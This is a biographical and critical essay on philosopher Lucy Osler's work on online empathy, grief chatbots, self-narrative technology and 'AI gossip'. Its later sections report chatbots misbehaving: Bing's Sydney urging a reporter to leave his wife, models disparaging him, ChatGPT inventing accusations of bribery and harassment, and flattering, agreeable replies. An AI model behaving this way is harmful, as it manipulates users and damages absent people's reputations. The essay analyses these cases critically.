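# Lucy Osler: career and work on technology and mind

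## Training and posts, from law to a lectureship at Exeter

Lucy Osler is a lecturer in philosophy at the University of Exeter who studies how people experience one another, themselves and reality through digital technology. Writers on chatbots cite her mostly for arguing that people can "hallucinate with" an AI system, when a false belief develops from the conversation itself. Live Science, in *AI hallucinations work both ways, study shows*, and McGill University's science office both discussed her argument in 2026.

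### Education

Osler studied philosophy at Durham University from 2006 to 2009 and then turned to law. According to her curriculum vitae, she took two courses at BPP Law School in London and passed both with distinction. These were the Graduate Diploma in Law (2009–2010), a conversion course for graduates in other subjects, and the Legal Practice Course (2010–2011), then the usual vocational stage for future solicitors in England and Wales. In 2015 she returned to philosophy, starting a two-year master's degree in phenomenology and philosophy of mind at the University of Copenhagen.

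Phenomenology is the philosophical study of the structures of experience as people live it. A phenomenologist studying passengers waiting for a late bus would ask what makes their experience one of waiting, rather than measure how far they overestimate the delay, as a psychologist might. Every vehicle that turns the corner looks for a moment as if it might be the bus, and the rest of the street recedes because attention is on what has not yet come. Phenomenologists hold that features like these belong to waiting in general, not just to one passenger's experience, so readers can check the description against their own. Osler applied the method to mental illness early. Her Cardiff University staff profile, *Dr Lucy Osler*, gives the title of her master's thesis as "Depression and the Erosion of We-Experiences". A we-experience is one that people have together, as "ours".

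She wrote her doctorate at Exeter between 2017 and 2020, funded by Britain's Arts and Humanities Research Council. Giovanna Colombetti, a philosopher of emotion and the body, was her primary supervisor, and Joel Krueger also advised her. Krueger has since become her most frequent co-author, on nine of the 36 articles and chapters in her curriculum vitae, and much of their joint work is on technology. The doctoral project seems to have narrowed over time. An author biography from those years, Question's *Lucy Osler*, describes its subject as the experience that spaces, people and things have atmospheres. Osler (2021) deposited the finished thesis, *Interpersonal atmospheres*, that January. It focuses on people and treats the felt mood of a person or group as something that others perceive through a bodily form of empathy. She restricted access to the text because she was submitting it to a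 publisher as a book. Her publication list from spring 2026 includes articles on the same theme, but no such book.

Osler uses "empathy" as phenomenologists do, to mean perceiving another person's experience in their expression. In ordinary English, the word usually means sharing a person's feeling or feeling sorry for them. Suppose a man forgets a client's name in a meeting, and his colleagues see his embarrassment in his reddening face and in the way he looks down at his papers. They have all empathised with him in Osler's sense, even if they don't feel embarrassed themselves, and even if one of them dislikes him and enjoys the moment.

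This definition is disputed. On a rival view, the colleagues see only a red face and infer the embarrassment, too quickly to notice that they are doing so. Osler entered the debate before she began her doctorate. In a 2016 article, she answered the philosopher Shannon Spaulding's critique of "direct social perception", the thesis that people can perceive at least some of what others feel and intend. The dispute also matters for her later work on technology, because if empathy works through expression, someone has to explain how much of it remains when people communicate by video or text.

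### Copenhagen and Cardiff

Osler's first research post after the doctorate took her back to Copenhagen. In 2020, the Center for Subjectivity Research announced that she would join on 1 January 2021 as a postdoctoral researcher on *Antagonistic Political Emotions*, a project under the philosopher Thomas Szanto. The Austrian Science Fund lists its grant for the project as €386,169. The researchers studied emotions such as resentment, indignation, distrust and hatred, which seem to set political groups against one another. They asked what it is like to have such emotions, when the emotions are appropriate, and how they help to form groups.

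Part of the project concerned life online, a subject Osler already worked on. On its project page, *Antagonistic Political Emotions*, the center asked how political emotions lead to "affective enclaves" and divide insiders from outsiders, "in particular in online spaces". Osler helped organise a workshop on such enclaves in October 2021 and later published an article on indignation and the internet during the Covid-19 pandemic.

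The project also led to a book, *For, Against, Together* (Osler and Szanto 2026), which Cambridge University Press published in June 2026. Its roughly 400 pages collect work by philosophers, political theorists and social psychologists. The book takes its title from a conference held in Copenhagen on 7 and 8 September 2022. According to the Center for Subjectivity Research's programme, Osler organised the conference with Szanto and Ruth Rebecca Tietjen, another researcher on the project, and gave a paper titled "What Makes a Political Emotion Antagonistic Anyway?" The emotions that divide people also bind them. Anger at a government, for example, sets protesters against ministers but also gives the protesters something in common and a sense of belonging. The editors therefore resist sorting political emotions into positive and negative ones, and the contributors examine antagonism in climate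 activism, online extremism, elections and everyday civic life. The book is somewhat separate from Osler's writing on devices and chatbots, but it shares that work's interest in how feelings form groups.

In 2022 Osler won a €250,000 Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowship, a European Union award for postdoctoral researchers. It would have funded her project "See you online?", but she declined it to take a permanent lectureship at Cardiff University. She started there that September, after a two-month visit to a research group on situated cognition in Osnabrück, Germany. A British lectureship combines research with teaching and corresponds roughly to an American assistant professorship.

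At Cardiff she taught a third-year course on social life online, a second-year course on the philosophy of feminism and a master's course called "Other People". She directed the master's programme in 2024–2025. She won two grants of £4,000 each, one for a project on social media, emotions and mental health, and the other for work with the University of Connecticut on digital technology, identity and gender. Her publications by then covered anorexia, depression, addiction, envy and loneliness as well as the internet. In her Cardiff profile, Osler described their common theme as "how we experience and connect with other people".

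### Exeter since 2025

Osler returned to Exeter as a permanent lecturer in 2025. Her curriculum vitae from spring 2026 and the biography that The Portobello Bookshop carries beside *For, Against, Together* both list her as a lecturer there. Because of the move, she spent only two months, October and November 2025, of a six-month fellowship at Human Abilities, a centre for advanced studies in Berlin. Human Abilities' *Two Junior Fellowships* lists the centre's main fields as metaphysics, epistemology and the philosophy of action. During her stay, Osler took part in a workshop on the self as a political problem, where she spoke about AI companions and how their users relate to themselves.

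By 2025, most of Osler's public work was about AI. Of the ten talks she lists for 2024, only one, in December, has AI in its title. Of the seventeen she lists for 2025, fifteen concern AI or chatbots. She also wrote about "AI psychosis", a popular label, but not a recognised diagnosis, for psychotic symptoms linked to chatbot use. Her first paper on the subject appeared as a preprint in August 2025, and the journal *Philosophy & Technology* published it in 2026. A follow-up, *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, also appeared in 2026.

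Her interest predates this burst of activity. In a 2026 Nautilus interview about chatbots and delusions, *Why You're More Likely to Develop AI-Psychosis than to Join a Cult*, she said she should have published on the subject four years earlier, when she first thought about it. Her earlier work partly supports this timeline. She gave a talk in Copenhagen in December 2021 on "communing with the dead online", and the paper she and Krueger published under that title the next year deals with chatbots. But the paper is about grief, so it shows an early interest in chatbots as company without establishing when she began thinking about delusions.

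Her teaching has also moved toward technology. In 2025–2026 she taught a first-year introduction to AI and a third-year course on digital society at Exeter, and an online seminar on AI for the Foundation for Philosophical Orientation in the United States. She co-supervises three doctoral students, at Exeter, Cardiff and the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. She has done much less work outside universities. In early 2021 she consulted for the research firm Stripe Partners and for an Aspen Institute roundtable on loneliness.

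She is also vice-president of the European Philosophical Society for the Study of Emotions and an associate editor of two journals that roughly match the two halves of her research, *Philosophy of AI* and the society's own *Passion*. *Passion* appears twice a year and, according to *About the Journal*, takes work on emotion from any philosophical tradition.

Osler organised a workshop at Exeter on 10 and 11 February 2026, with £2,000 from the Society for Applied Philosophy. According to the society's *Social AI workshop*, the aim was to understand how people relate to systems that companies design as conversational partners, emotional supports, friends or lovers. Pii Telakivi spoke on remembering with AI, Kris Goffin on whether users treat chatbots as a kind of fiction, and Rob Clowes on what sort of thing an AI companion is. Allister Lee, a doctoral student whom Osler and Krueger supervise,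 used the work of Edith Stein, an early phenomenologist of empathy, to discuss chatbots that flatter users. The event closed with a panel of Osler, Krueger and two other Exeter philosophers, Tom Roberts and Shane Glackin.

### Other people and Otto's notebook

Osler lists phenomenological approaches to intersubjectivity among her specialisms. Intersubjectivity covers the relations between experiencing subjects, including the sense that the world is there for others too. For example, a woman reading at home hears a thud upstairs and sees that her husband has also looked up. Without speaking, they can now both treat the thud as an event in the house and go and investigate. If he had kept reading, she might have wondered whether she had heard anything. People rely on this sort of confirmation all day, mostly without noticing it.

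The last idea, distributed cognition, comes from a different tradition. It is the view that remembering, believing or reasoning can span a person and the tools or people they rely on. In *Hallucinating with AI* (2025), Osler introduces it through a thought experiment that the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers published in 1998. Inga wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. She remembers where it is and goes there. Otto wants to go too, but he has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he needs to remember in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the address in it and sets off.

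Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto's notebook does the same job for him as Inga's memory does for her: it holds the address until it is needed and then guides him to the museum. If doing that job makes Inga's stored information part of her memory, then the notebook is part of Otto's, and his mind extends beyond his skull. One can resist the last step, because Otto plainly depends on the notebook but could do so without its being part of his mind, as a climber depends on a rope without its being part of her body.

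Later writers loosened the argument by no longer requiring external aids to resemble the brain's own memory. Evelyn Tribble described how actors at the Globe Theatre in London remembered an enormous number of parts with the help of props, plot diagrams and the layout of the stage. John Sutton pointed out that such aids are "nothing like" memory in the brain. They help because they do what the brain does badly, and actor and stage together produce the remembering.

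Osler agrees with those who treat distributed cognition as a matter of degree. Her criteria, which follow Richard Heersmink, include how easily a person can reach the tool, how long they rely on it, how much they trust it, how closely it is tailored to them, and how far it changes what they can do. Otto's notebook scores high on all of these, while a metro map that a tourist uses for three days scores low. She stays neutral on whether cases like Otto's, at the top of the scale, should be called extended mind. This lets her avoid the dispute over where the mind ends, but if nearly all thinking is distributed to some extent, we learn little from calling a case distributed until someone shows how strong the reliance is and in what respects.

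Other people can also be part of the process. When a long-married couple recall an event together, each supplies details the other has forgotten, and the resulting memory belongs to neither of them alone. Osler adds that they also give each other a shared sense that "this is how things were", the same intersubjective confirmation as in the example of the thud upstairs, but applied to the past. Partners check and correct one another, but Osler, citing the philosopher Regina Fabry, notes that they can also mislead each other, by accident or on purpose, and change each other's beliefs about events and about themselves.

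## Empathy and togetherness online

In her doctoral thesis, *Interpersonal atmospheres*, Osler argued that an atmosphere that comes from people, such as the happy atmosphere of a party or the tense one of a family dinner, is "not a what but a how": a way of perceiving people rather than a further thing perceived alongside them. Her account is less mysterious than those of some other philosophers, who take almost literally the idea that a mood hangs in the room. Hermann Schmitz, perhaps the best-known recent theorist of atmospheres, described them as feelings poured out into space.

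In *Political Emotions and Political Atmospheres*, a chapter that builds on the thesis, Osler and Szanto give the example of Audrey, who walks in on an arguing couple and feels the tension before they notice her. Suppose the two have gone quiet, and the man is wiping a clean worktop while the woman scrolls on her phone. Neither action looks tense on its own, but Audrey perceives how they fit together, with each person avoiding the other. She does so partly with her body, by stiffening and stopping in the doorway. She is empathising with the pair, or in Osler's terms, with a "they".

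As with empathy in general, Audrey can perceive a mood without sharing it. Osler and Szanto point out that she can also get an atmosphere wrong, for example by thinking a crowd shares a feeling when its members don't see themselves as sharing anything. This is a reason to treat sensing an atmosphere as perception, since a mere feeling could not be mistaken about anyone else.

Places are harder to explain this way, because lighting and music seem to have atmospheres of their own. Osler and Szanto answer that surroundings shape what people do. Single desks in a library, for example, encourage readers to sit apart and keep quiet. That doesn't explain why an empty church can feel solemn, although Osler argues in the thesis that her account can at least help us understand places without people.

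The thesis closes with online atmospheres. These can exist only if people can perceive one another's expressions without being in the same room, and Osler argued in a separate article that they can.

### Can a text message show a feeling?

Two prominent critics of online life, the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the German psychiatrist and philosopher Thomas Fuchs, held that people leave their bodies behind when they go online. Fuchs concluded that genuine empathy was therefore impossible there. In *Taking empathy online* (2021), Osler replied that they had confused two ways of experiencing a body. A surgeon taking out an appendix attends to the body as a physical object, while a woman who sees her sister crying attends to what phenomenologists call the lived body, a living, expressive subject. Osler argued that empathy requires access to the lived body, and that the critics had shown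 only that people leave the physical body behind.

On this view, the lived body extends beyond the skin. We can hear anger in a voice from downstairs without seeing the speaker. The French phenomenologist Maurice Merleau-Ponty observed that a blind man feels the cobbles at the tip of his cane and no longer notices the cane as an object. Osler adds the example of someone with a prosthetic arm who shakes both fists at a colleague for spilling coffee over her lecture notes. It would be odd to claim that the colleague's empathy extends to only one of the fists.

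Video is the easier case for online empathy. Osler describes a Skype call with a friend, Frida, whose amusement she hears in her chuckle. A critic might object that Osler sees only a picture of Frida, like a photograph of a child. Osler answers by drawing on what Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, thought was distinctive about pictures. A photograph shows a past moment, and the space in it is separate from the room where it hangs. Frida is there now, and she can walk out of frame or turn the screen to show more of her bedroom, so the screen works more like a window. Although technology comes between the friends, Osler's empathy is still direct, because theories of empathy use "direct" to mean only "without inference", and she doesn't have to infer Frida's amusement.

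Osler grants that seeing Frida as really there may be some kind of illusion, though one with the same structure as ordinary perception. This concession matters more than she allows, because someone who mistook a recording for a live call could have much the same experience, at least for a while, with nobody at the other end. Osler could reply that empathy is also fallible face to face, but then the call is an encounter because of the live connection, not because of how it feels.

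Text is the controversial case. Osler imagines messaging Diego on WhatsApp about his new partner, without seeing his face or hearing his voice. Her argument starts from Merleau-Ponty's claim that speech "accomplishes" thought rather than reporting it. People often find out what they think or feel by talking it through. If so, their words are part of the experience, much as a smile is part of someone's happiness, and a listener can perceive the experience in them. Texting is close to talking because people take turns, write informally and often reply at once. Diego discovers how excited he is as he types, and his pace, emojis and wild punctuation partly replace tone and gesture. Osler does not consider letters and emails, because they differ in timing and in how much the two people interact.

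Fuchs's objection is most plausible here. The reader sees only text on a screen, and the person who typed it is somewhere else and may be in a different mood by now. Fuchs thinks the reader fills the gaps with her own expectations until the other person becomes "a projection surface". Osler replies that anyone who has argued by text knows how much another person's messages can surprise them, which would be strange if they were encountering only their own projections. Osler also argues that a reader must take words as someone's expression before she can project a feeling onto them or infer one from them. Phenomenologists already regard taking words this way as empathy.

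Neither reply quite shows that a reader perceives Diego's excitement rather than infers it. Inferences can surprise people too, as when someone sees a pile of unopened post and realises that her neighbour is away. And a reader may see at once that a message expresses something, yet still have to work out what. But Osler places empathy on a spectrum, from barely recognising someone as an embodied subject to grasping a close friend's subtlest moods. Her replies do support her stated conclusion, which is only that some of this empathy is available in some online encounters.

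Osler also considers how little a screen shows. In experiments with point-light displays, people see only a few moving dots that mark someone's joints, yet they can still perceive some of the person's actions and emotions. Sparse detail therefore need not rule out empathy, although it makes mistakes more likely. Delay is a harder problem for her, because phenomenologists usually describe empathy as directed at what another person is experiencing now, and a message may be hours old when someone reads it. Osler suggests that the present that two people share can stretch with their expectations, as when someone gets used to a conversation partner who takes longer to answer, but she leaves the question open. In *Empathy, Togetherness and Familiarity*, she also rejects the view that people can empathise online only with those they already know offline.

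### Being together without sharing a room

Two people can perceive each other's feelings without sharing anything. In *Feeling togetherness online*, Osler (2019) had already asked what sharing requires and whether people can do it through a screen. She drew on Gerda Walther, a German phenomenologist who wrote about communities in 1923. In Osler's example, she sits in a cinema between a friend and a stranger. All three watch the same film and may be aware of one another, but the friend's enjoyment makes the jokes funnier for Osler, and the two friends feel that they are watching together. For Walther, an "actual" we-experience requires a common object, mutual awareness, experiences that depend on each other, and a bond that everyone involved feels.

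Walther also described a habitual togetherness that remains in the background of a friendship or marriage. Osler compares messaging her partner about dinner with messaging an electrician about the boiler. Both exchanges are practical, but only the first belongs to a relationship that the two people think of as "ours". Members of a church can feel something similar toward believers they have never met, and so can people on a website devoted to a shared interest. This is the most secure part of Osler's case because it doesn't depend on empathy online. Even if Fuchs is right about text, a couple could still feel this togetherness while messaging about dinner.

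Actual we-experiences do depend on empathy, so Osler is more careful about them. She thinks two friends discussing a book over Skype can probably have one. She argues only that nobody has yet ruled out we-experiences through avatars and chat apps. Someone on a chat app may have left to make tea while her friend is still typing, but a friend who nods at the right moments may not be listening either.

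### What changes on a screen

In the 2019 paper, Osler objected to the assumption that meeting people online is always essentially different from meeting them offline. In *Sociality and Embodiment* (2022), Osler and Dan Zahavi, a leading phenomenologist of social life, argued against the opposite assumption, which arose during the pandemic, that video calls could simply replace meeting in person. They describe several differences between the two. On a call, a woman can see her friend's tears but can't hug her. If someone waves during a large Zoom meeting, nobody can tell whom the wave is for, so it is hard to exchange a private look. Colleagues don't bump into one another in a corridor, and they spend the meeting looking at their own faces.

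Osler and Zahavi conclude that online encounters are forms of social life in their own right. This limits Osler's earlier claim without overturning it. She can still perceive Frida's amusement on a call, but much of what normally surrounds that perception is missing. The differences can also be an advantage. Some autistic people find it easier to talk when they needn't manage their own body language or read other people's, and people who face violence or abuse in person have good reason to prefer distance. Osler and Zahavi point readers to a contrasting view of the lost corridors in "Taking Watsuji online", a 2022 article by Osler and Krueger on expression and "betweenness" in online spaces. Betweenness is the Japanese philosopher Watsuji Tetsurō's term for the relations in which people exist as persons.

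Avatars seem to offer even less than video. Critics say that an avatar has few gestures, and that its user must choose each one deliberately and other users must then decode it. In *Expressive Avatars*, Ekdahl and Osler (2023) tested these claims against interviews with ten Danish esports professionals, which David Ekdahl gathered in 2018 and 2019. All ten played League of Legends, a game in which two teams of five fight on a map seen from above. The avatars are fantasy creatures with a few set gestures, which players hardly use once a match begins.

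The players nevertheless described seeing one another in the way the avatars moved. Loke, a head coach, said he would notice the difference if different people controlled identical avatars. Lyn, a trainer, found "little humanity in the interaction" even with bots that were powerful and unpredictable. Ekdahl and Osler explain this with the psychiatrist Daniel Stern's idea of vitality, the way someone does something, such as waving shyly or exuberantly. A player who clicks hundreds of times a minute has such a style without choosing it, and an experienced opponent sees it without decoding anything.

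This extends Osler's claim to bodies that look nothing like their owners, but the evidence comes from expert players, and a beginner might see only a blur. The interviews show how players experience a match, which is what interests a phenomenologist, but not how often they could tell human players from bots without being told.

### When togetherness harms or fails

Togetherness isn't always good for the people who feel it. In "ProAna worlds" (2021), Osler and Krueger discuss pro-anorexia communities as echo chambers, groups whose members mostly hear their own views repeated and learn to discount outsiders. They consider what members feel, as well as what they hear and whom they believe. Walther's account suggests why feeling would matter. Someone who feels understood only in one group has a reason to stay, and may hear a relative's criticism of the group as an attack on the people she belongs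 with. The same bond can also be a comfort. Osler and Zahavi count these communities among the marginalised and often stigmatised groups that have flourished online.

Depressed people may long for such a bond and be unable to feel it. Osler (2022), in *An illness of isolation, a disease of disconnection*, returned to the subject of her master's thesis and asked what depressed people lose. They can still be among friends and still perceive what other people feel. The isolation hurts partly because they can see how easily everyone else gets along. One man Osler quotes played on a basketball team, had a roommate and many friends, and felt completely alone.

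Her explanation is that sharing an experience requires people to let their differences recede. If two people are doing a jigsaw and one has mild backache, she may forget it as they work, but severe pain keeps her attention on what she alone is going through. Osler argues that exhaustion and anxiety can do the same in depression. So can the conviction that nobody could understand, because a person who feels misunderstood won't readily see herself as "one of us".

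Osler takes most of her descriptions of depression from a single book, the sociologist David Karp's *Speaking of Sadness*, and warns that they don't cover every case. Other phenomenologists say that depressed people come to feel their bodies as a barrier between themselves and the world. Osler's *Bodily saturation and social disconnectedness in depression* offers an alternative to this view. Krueger and his co-authors, writing on loneliness in depression, anorexia and autism, stress that lonely people experience social goods as absent. Osler finds this close to her own account, but she hesitates to call the disconnection of depression an emotion, since emotions tend to pass. In her view, the disconnection can last long enough to wear away habitual togetherness too, so that even old friends no longer feel like "us".

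## From phones and self-tracking to chatbots

Osler's work on empathy always involved contact with another person, such as Frida on Skype or Diego on WhatsApp. From 2019 she and Krueger also examined how technology affects the person using it. Krueger had already written about how people use music and familiar places to manage their feelings, and they began by applying this idea to the internet.

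### Managing moods with a phone

Psychologists use "emotion regulation" to mean what people do to change what they feel, how strongly or for how long. Most have studied it as something that happens inside the individual, as when someone holds back her anger in a meeting. In *Engineering Affect* (2019), Krueger and Osler argue that people also regulate their emotions by arranging their surroundings. A woman might dim the lights and put on quiet music after work, so that the room calms her while she thinks about other things. Krueger and Osler call such surroundings an "affective niche", by analogy with the nests and burrows that animals build. A niche works best when its owner trusts it, has adapted it to her needs and is so used to it that she hardly notices it.

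The internet brings other people into the niche. Krueger and Osler's main example is Stella, a fictional woman who lives alone. Her voice assistant turns on the lights and music as she comes in. She watches a trashy celebrity programme over video with a friend in another city. At bedtime she talks to a chatbot that imitates her dead grandmother, using a voice built from old recordings. Krueger and Osler write that they embellished only slightly and that the technology already existed in 2019.

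Stella chose these devices, but other people designed them for their own purposes. When Instagram began ordering posts by algorithm instead of by date, users stayed longer and saw more adverts. Stella may put a beautifying filter on a selfie to cheer herself up, enjoy her friends' compliments, and come away less happy with her actual face. She may also come to depend on her devices. If she always uses a playlist to cope with noisy children on the bus, she will have had no practice at ignoring them when her headphones break.

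Stella is invented, so her case can show how such dependence would work but not how common it is. Krueger and Osler also mention a real case, the near-total internet shutdown in Iran in November 2019, when people reported feeling distressed and emotionally cut off. But people living through a political crackdown have many other reasons for distress. Krueger and Osler end the paper by leaving open whether people experience AI in interpersonal terms at all, a question that Stella's conversations with her "grandmother" make pressing.

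### Chatbots of the dead

Krueger and Osler returned to the question in *Communing with the Dead Online* (2022), which appeared about two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Their main example was a real chatbot modelled on Roman Mazurenko, who died suddenly in 2015. His friend Eugenia Kuyda, a technology entrepreneur, built it from thousands of their Telegram messages and a much larger body of Russian text. His friends and his mother wrote to it.

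Krueger and Osler start from what a bereaved person loses. A widow who used to tell her husband about her day has lost those conversations as well as him. He might have shared her outrage at a colleague's remark, or persuaded her that the colleague meant no harm. Krueger and Osler call such patterns "habits of intimacy", which include conversation, help with emotions and shared time. On an older view, often attributed to Freud, the widow should detach herself from her husband and move on. Defenders of "continuing bonds" reply that she can keep a changed relationship with him. A grave or a photograph can support this bond, but for some people a chatbot might support it better, because it answers in something like his manner and is available at any hour.

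The part about shared time draws on the poet Denise Riley, who wrote after her son's death that time had stopped for her while it flowed on for everyone else. This was painful, but it was also a way of staying with him. Krueger and Osler suggest that talking to a chatbot can create a brief period of this stopped time within an ordinary day.

They also count learning about the dead as a benefit. One of Roman Mazurenko's friends said the bot's advice helped him know Roman more deeply. I doubt this is a general benefit, since a sentence generated in Roman's style may express nothing he ever thought, and he can no longer correct it.

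The philosophers Patrick Stokes and Adam Buben object that such chatbots replace the dead instead of helping us remember them. Stokes compares using one to buying a new pet of the same breed and giving it the old one's name. He thinks this turns the dead into a means to our comfort and implies that they were replaceable all along. Drawing on Shelly Kagan and Michael Cholbi, Krueger and Osler also worry that a replacement would deprive people of the chance to learn who they are by going through grief, painful as it is.

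Krueger and Osler agree that replacing the dead would be wrong, but they deny that most users want to do so or that a chatbot could replace the dead. It offers only "thin reciprocity", because the widow can tell it about her day but it has had no day to tell her about. They also think that users treat the exchange as a kind of make-believe. Kuyda knows that Roman is dead but writes as if he could answer, much as people hold imaginary conversations with dead friends, and the pretence helps to sustain a real bond.

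Some philosophers hold that we engage in a similar pretence with everyone, because we can never verify that other people have beliefs and desires. Krueger and Osler reject this, since they think people can perceive one another's feelings directly. They apply the idea of pretence only to machines, so their account doesn't treat Kuyda's chatbot as equivalent to Frida on Skype.

Both replies depend on users continuing to notice what is missing. Stokes worried that better imitations in the future might give them fewer reminders. Krueger and Osler's evidence can't settle this, because most of it comes from one article in The Verge that quotes people who had known Mazurenko. They also concede that companies have a financial reason to keep mourners talking, and so to prolong their grief. In an interview with Coda Story, Krueger imagined a chatbot of a dead father consoling his daughter by recommending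 a new drink at Starbucks. Krueger, whose own father had died during the research, was undecided about whether he would want a chatbot of him. Osler said she was much more concerned about companies selling data or deliberately making the bots addictive.

Other writers have tended to see the paper as optimistic. *Chatting with the Dead* (Blog of the APA, 2024) does so, and *The Ethics of 'Deathbots'* (2022) calls the paper's outlook "rather positive" before proposing that governments regulate the bots, perhaps as medical devices for people with prolonged grief disorder. Krueger and Osler's optimism is conditional, though. They defend a tool designed for grieving, and they doubt that a company that depends on user engagement for revenue would design one.

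### When a device helps tell the story

In *Narrative Railroading*, published online in December 2024, Osler wrote about devices that influence their users without conversation, by shaping the stories people tell about themselves.

She takes her account of these stories from the philosopher Peter Goldie, who thought that a person makes a narrative by selecting events, connecting them, and colouring them with feeling and judgement. Osler might say she worked from home because it was raining and she liked the idea of her coffee and comfortable clothes. Her mother might say that she was anxious about overdue work and used the rain as an excuse. Both versions describe the same morning, but the second could lead Osler to think of herself as a worrier, and people who see themselves that way may start to avoid things.

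Nobody does this selecting and connecting entirely in their head. Richard Heersmink, whose work on distributed cognition Osler also draws on, argued that photographs and digital records let people remember their lives more reliably and in more detail. Osler replies that devices also do some of the selecting, connecting and colouring. She borrows the word "railroading" from gaming, where it means a game master forcing players to follow a single plot. In narrative railroading, other people or devices narrow the stories a person can tell about herself. It comes in degrees and affects the future as well as the past. If someone watches a few pottery videos and TikTok shows her more, a passing interest may become part of who she thinks she is.

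Osler's clearest example of a device doing all this is in a later chapter, *Knowing oneself through and with AI* (2025). Apple Photos chooses pictures of a family's Christmases over the years, puts them in order and sets them to sentimental music, which gives the film its emotional tone. The film suggests a loving, supportive family, but it may leave out the angry faces, and it can't include the rows that nobody photographed.

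In the chapter, Osler also warns that someone who remembers her family or a past relationship as abusive might watch such a film and begin to doubt her own memory. She calls this a form of "environmental narrative gaslighting", adapting Regina Fabry's term for one person undermining another's confidence in telling her own story. Railroading, by contrast, requires no self-doubt. A viewer who happily accepts the film's version and tells it herself from then on also ends up with a narrower story.

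Family albums arguably do this too, since parents rarely photograph arguments, but an album stays as the family left it. Osler cites a thought experiment in which Robert Clowes gives Otto, the man with the notebook, an app for his favourite places in New York. The company changes its subscription plans, and the free version replaces his list with popular tourist attractions. Nobody could rewrite Otto's paper notebook from a distance for profit, though it could mislead him too.

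The chapter also covers self-tracking technology, which Osler credits with real benefits. For example, women who logged their symptoms in an app have helped doctors to diagnose endometriosis, which they often miss. But a fitness tracker records what it can easily measure, so its owner may start to treat her step count as her health. She may also overlook kindness and patience, which have no such number. Osler draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's point that numbers feel clear, and that people who feel they have understood something tend to stop asking about it. A government can exploit this by encouraging people to count steps and calories while it neglects the social and economic causes of ill health.

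Even accurate records can help or hinder. Anna Bortolan suggests that digital records can support a depressed person's sense of who she is. A mood tracker might show her that earlier episodes passed. Osler points out that someone who has recovered after many years might find such records an obstacle, because they keep presenting her as a depressed person.

Unlike diaries and trackers, chatbots answer. Osler imagines telling Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, about an uncomfortable conversation at work. It replies that she was brave, an interpretation she might not have reached by writing in a notebook. She describes chatbots as quasi-Others, meaning that many users experience them as other people without believing that they are. This can help a lonely person feel that someone recognises her, and people often find it easier to tell a machine about something embarrassing.

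Osler has three worries about this sort of help. Chatbots pick up prejudices from their training data, so they may nudge marginalised people toward more conventional accounts of their lives. Users may also defer to a chatbot's interpretation because it seems impartial and well informed. And because chatbots tend to agree with users and flatter them, users may have too much control over the story.

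Users may both defer to a chatbot and control it, though the two worries seem to conflict. Suppose a man describes a quarrel with his brother entirely from his own side. Relying on that description, the chatbot tells him that he behaved reasonably. He then treats the answer as a second opinion, although it is mostly his own. This is the most important step in the chapter because it explains how talking to a chatbot can feel like checking a story with somebody else. Like most of the chapter, it relies on examples and argument rather than a study of users.

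### Can chatbots gossip?

Chatbots also produce stories about people who aren't in the conversation. In *AI Gossip* (2025), Krueger and Osler start from other philosophers' view that chatbots "bullshit" in Harry Frankfurt's sense, producing text that looks true without concern for whether it is. Krueger and Osler argue that some of this bullshit is gossip.

They use a deliberately minimal definition. Gossip needs a speaker, a listener and an absent third person. It may be true or false, but it must go beyond common knowledge and evaluate the absent person, usually by suggesting they have broken some norm. "I hear Carmen is a nightmare to work with" is gossip, but "Devika has had a bad cold" is not.

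Their test case is Kevin Roose, a technology reporter at The New York Times. In early 2023 he published an account of a two-hour conversation with the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine. The chatbot called itself Sydney, said it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. The article went viral, and Microsoft severely restricted the chatbot. Friends and readers later sent Roose screenshots in which other chatbots, including some with no connection to Bing, gave hostile answers to questions about him. Google's Gemini referred to his "focus on sensationalism". Meta's Llama 3 wrote several paragraphs on his failings that ended with "I hate Kevin Roose".

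People observed those replies, but the explanation for them is a reasonable conjecture. AI researchers thought it likely that developers had trained later models on web pages about Sydney, and that the models came to associate Roose with its downfall. Krueger and Osler go further and treat the case as gossip passing from one bot to another because, as far as they know, no human had accused Roose of sensationalism or of manipulating Sydney. But a model might put such a criticism together from ordinary articles and arguments about the affair, rather than take it from another model. The screenshots are much stronger evidence that chatbots can gossip to users than that they gossip to each other.

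Krueger and Osler think gossip between bots may be the more dangerous kind. Human gossips have to keep their stories plausible, because a listener who hears an absurd claim may start to doubt everything else they say. Krueger and Osler call gossip between bots "feral" because it lacks this check, so a claim could grow more extreme as it spreads unnoticed. They give no example of a claim that did so, but the University of Exeter's press release about the paper, *Feral AI gossip with the potential to spread damage and shame*, describes the embellishment as something that already happens.

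A more basic objection is that gossip requires intention. People gossip to bond with a listener, to hurt a rival or because they enjoy it, and a chatbot has no such motives. Krueger and Osler accept that chatbots are not conscious and want nothing, but answer that the exchange still has the structure of gossip and can have a similar effect on the listener. Companies give chatbots a friendly tone, a memory of past conversations and a voice, which make users feel that the chatbot is confiding in them. Any intention belongs to the companies, which want users to feel close to their product.

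The word "gossip" fits fairly well when the listener is human, but less well between bots, which feel nothing. Krueger and Osler say only that exchanges between bots "mirror" some features of human gossip. In her 2026 interview with Nautilus, Osler said that they were "definitely using the word metaphorically" and had chosen it to be provocative. They sound more literal in the paper, where they ask whether chatbots can gossip and conclude that they can. But they also defend the word on practical grounds, which hold even if it is a metaphor. Calling chatbot errors "bullshit" rather than "hallucinations" directs attention to the companies that designed the systems, and Krueger and Osler hope that "gossip" will do the same while helping users to recognise it.

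The argument about harm also holds. If someone eats rocks because a chatbot told him to, he is the one who gets ill. But when someone believes a chatbot's gossip, it harms the person it is about, who may never have used a chatbot. An employer might ask one about an applicant, read that she is difficult, and hire somebody else without her ever finding out why. Krueger and Osler call such harms "technosocial" because they are social from the start and move between online and offline life. They include lost reputation, blacklisting and shame, as well as the anxiety and isolation that may follow.

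Some of this has happened. ChatGPT produced false statements that an Australian mayor had gone to prison for bribery, and cited a non-existent Washington Post article accusing an American legal scholar of sexual harassment. The term "defamation" arguably already covers these cases. The idea of gossip adds more in a case like Roose's, where a chatbot insinuates something about a person's character without stating a false fact that anyone could take to court. Roose, however, is a well-known journalist who could respond in a national newspaper. Krueger and Osler's definition sets celebrity gossip aside, but their real examples include few of the private people who would have most to fear from an employer's question.

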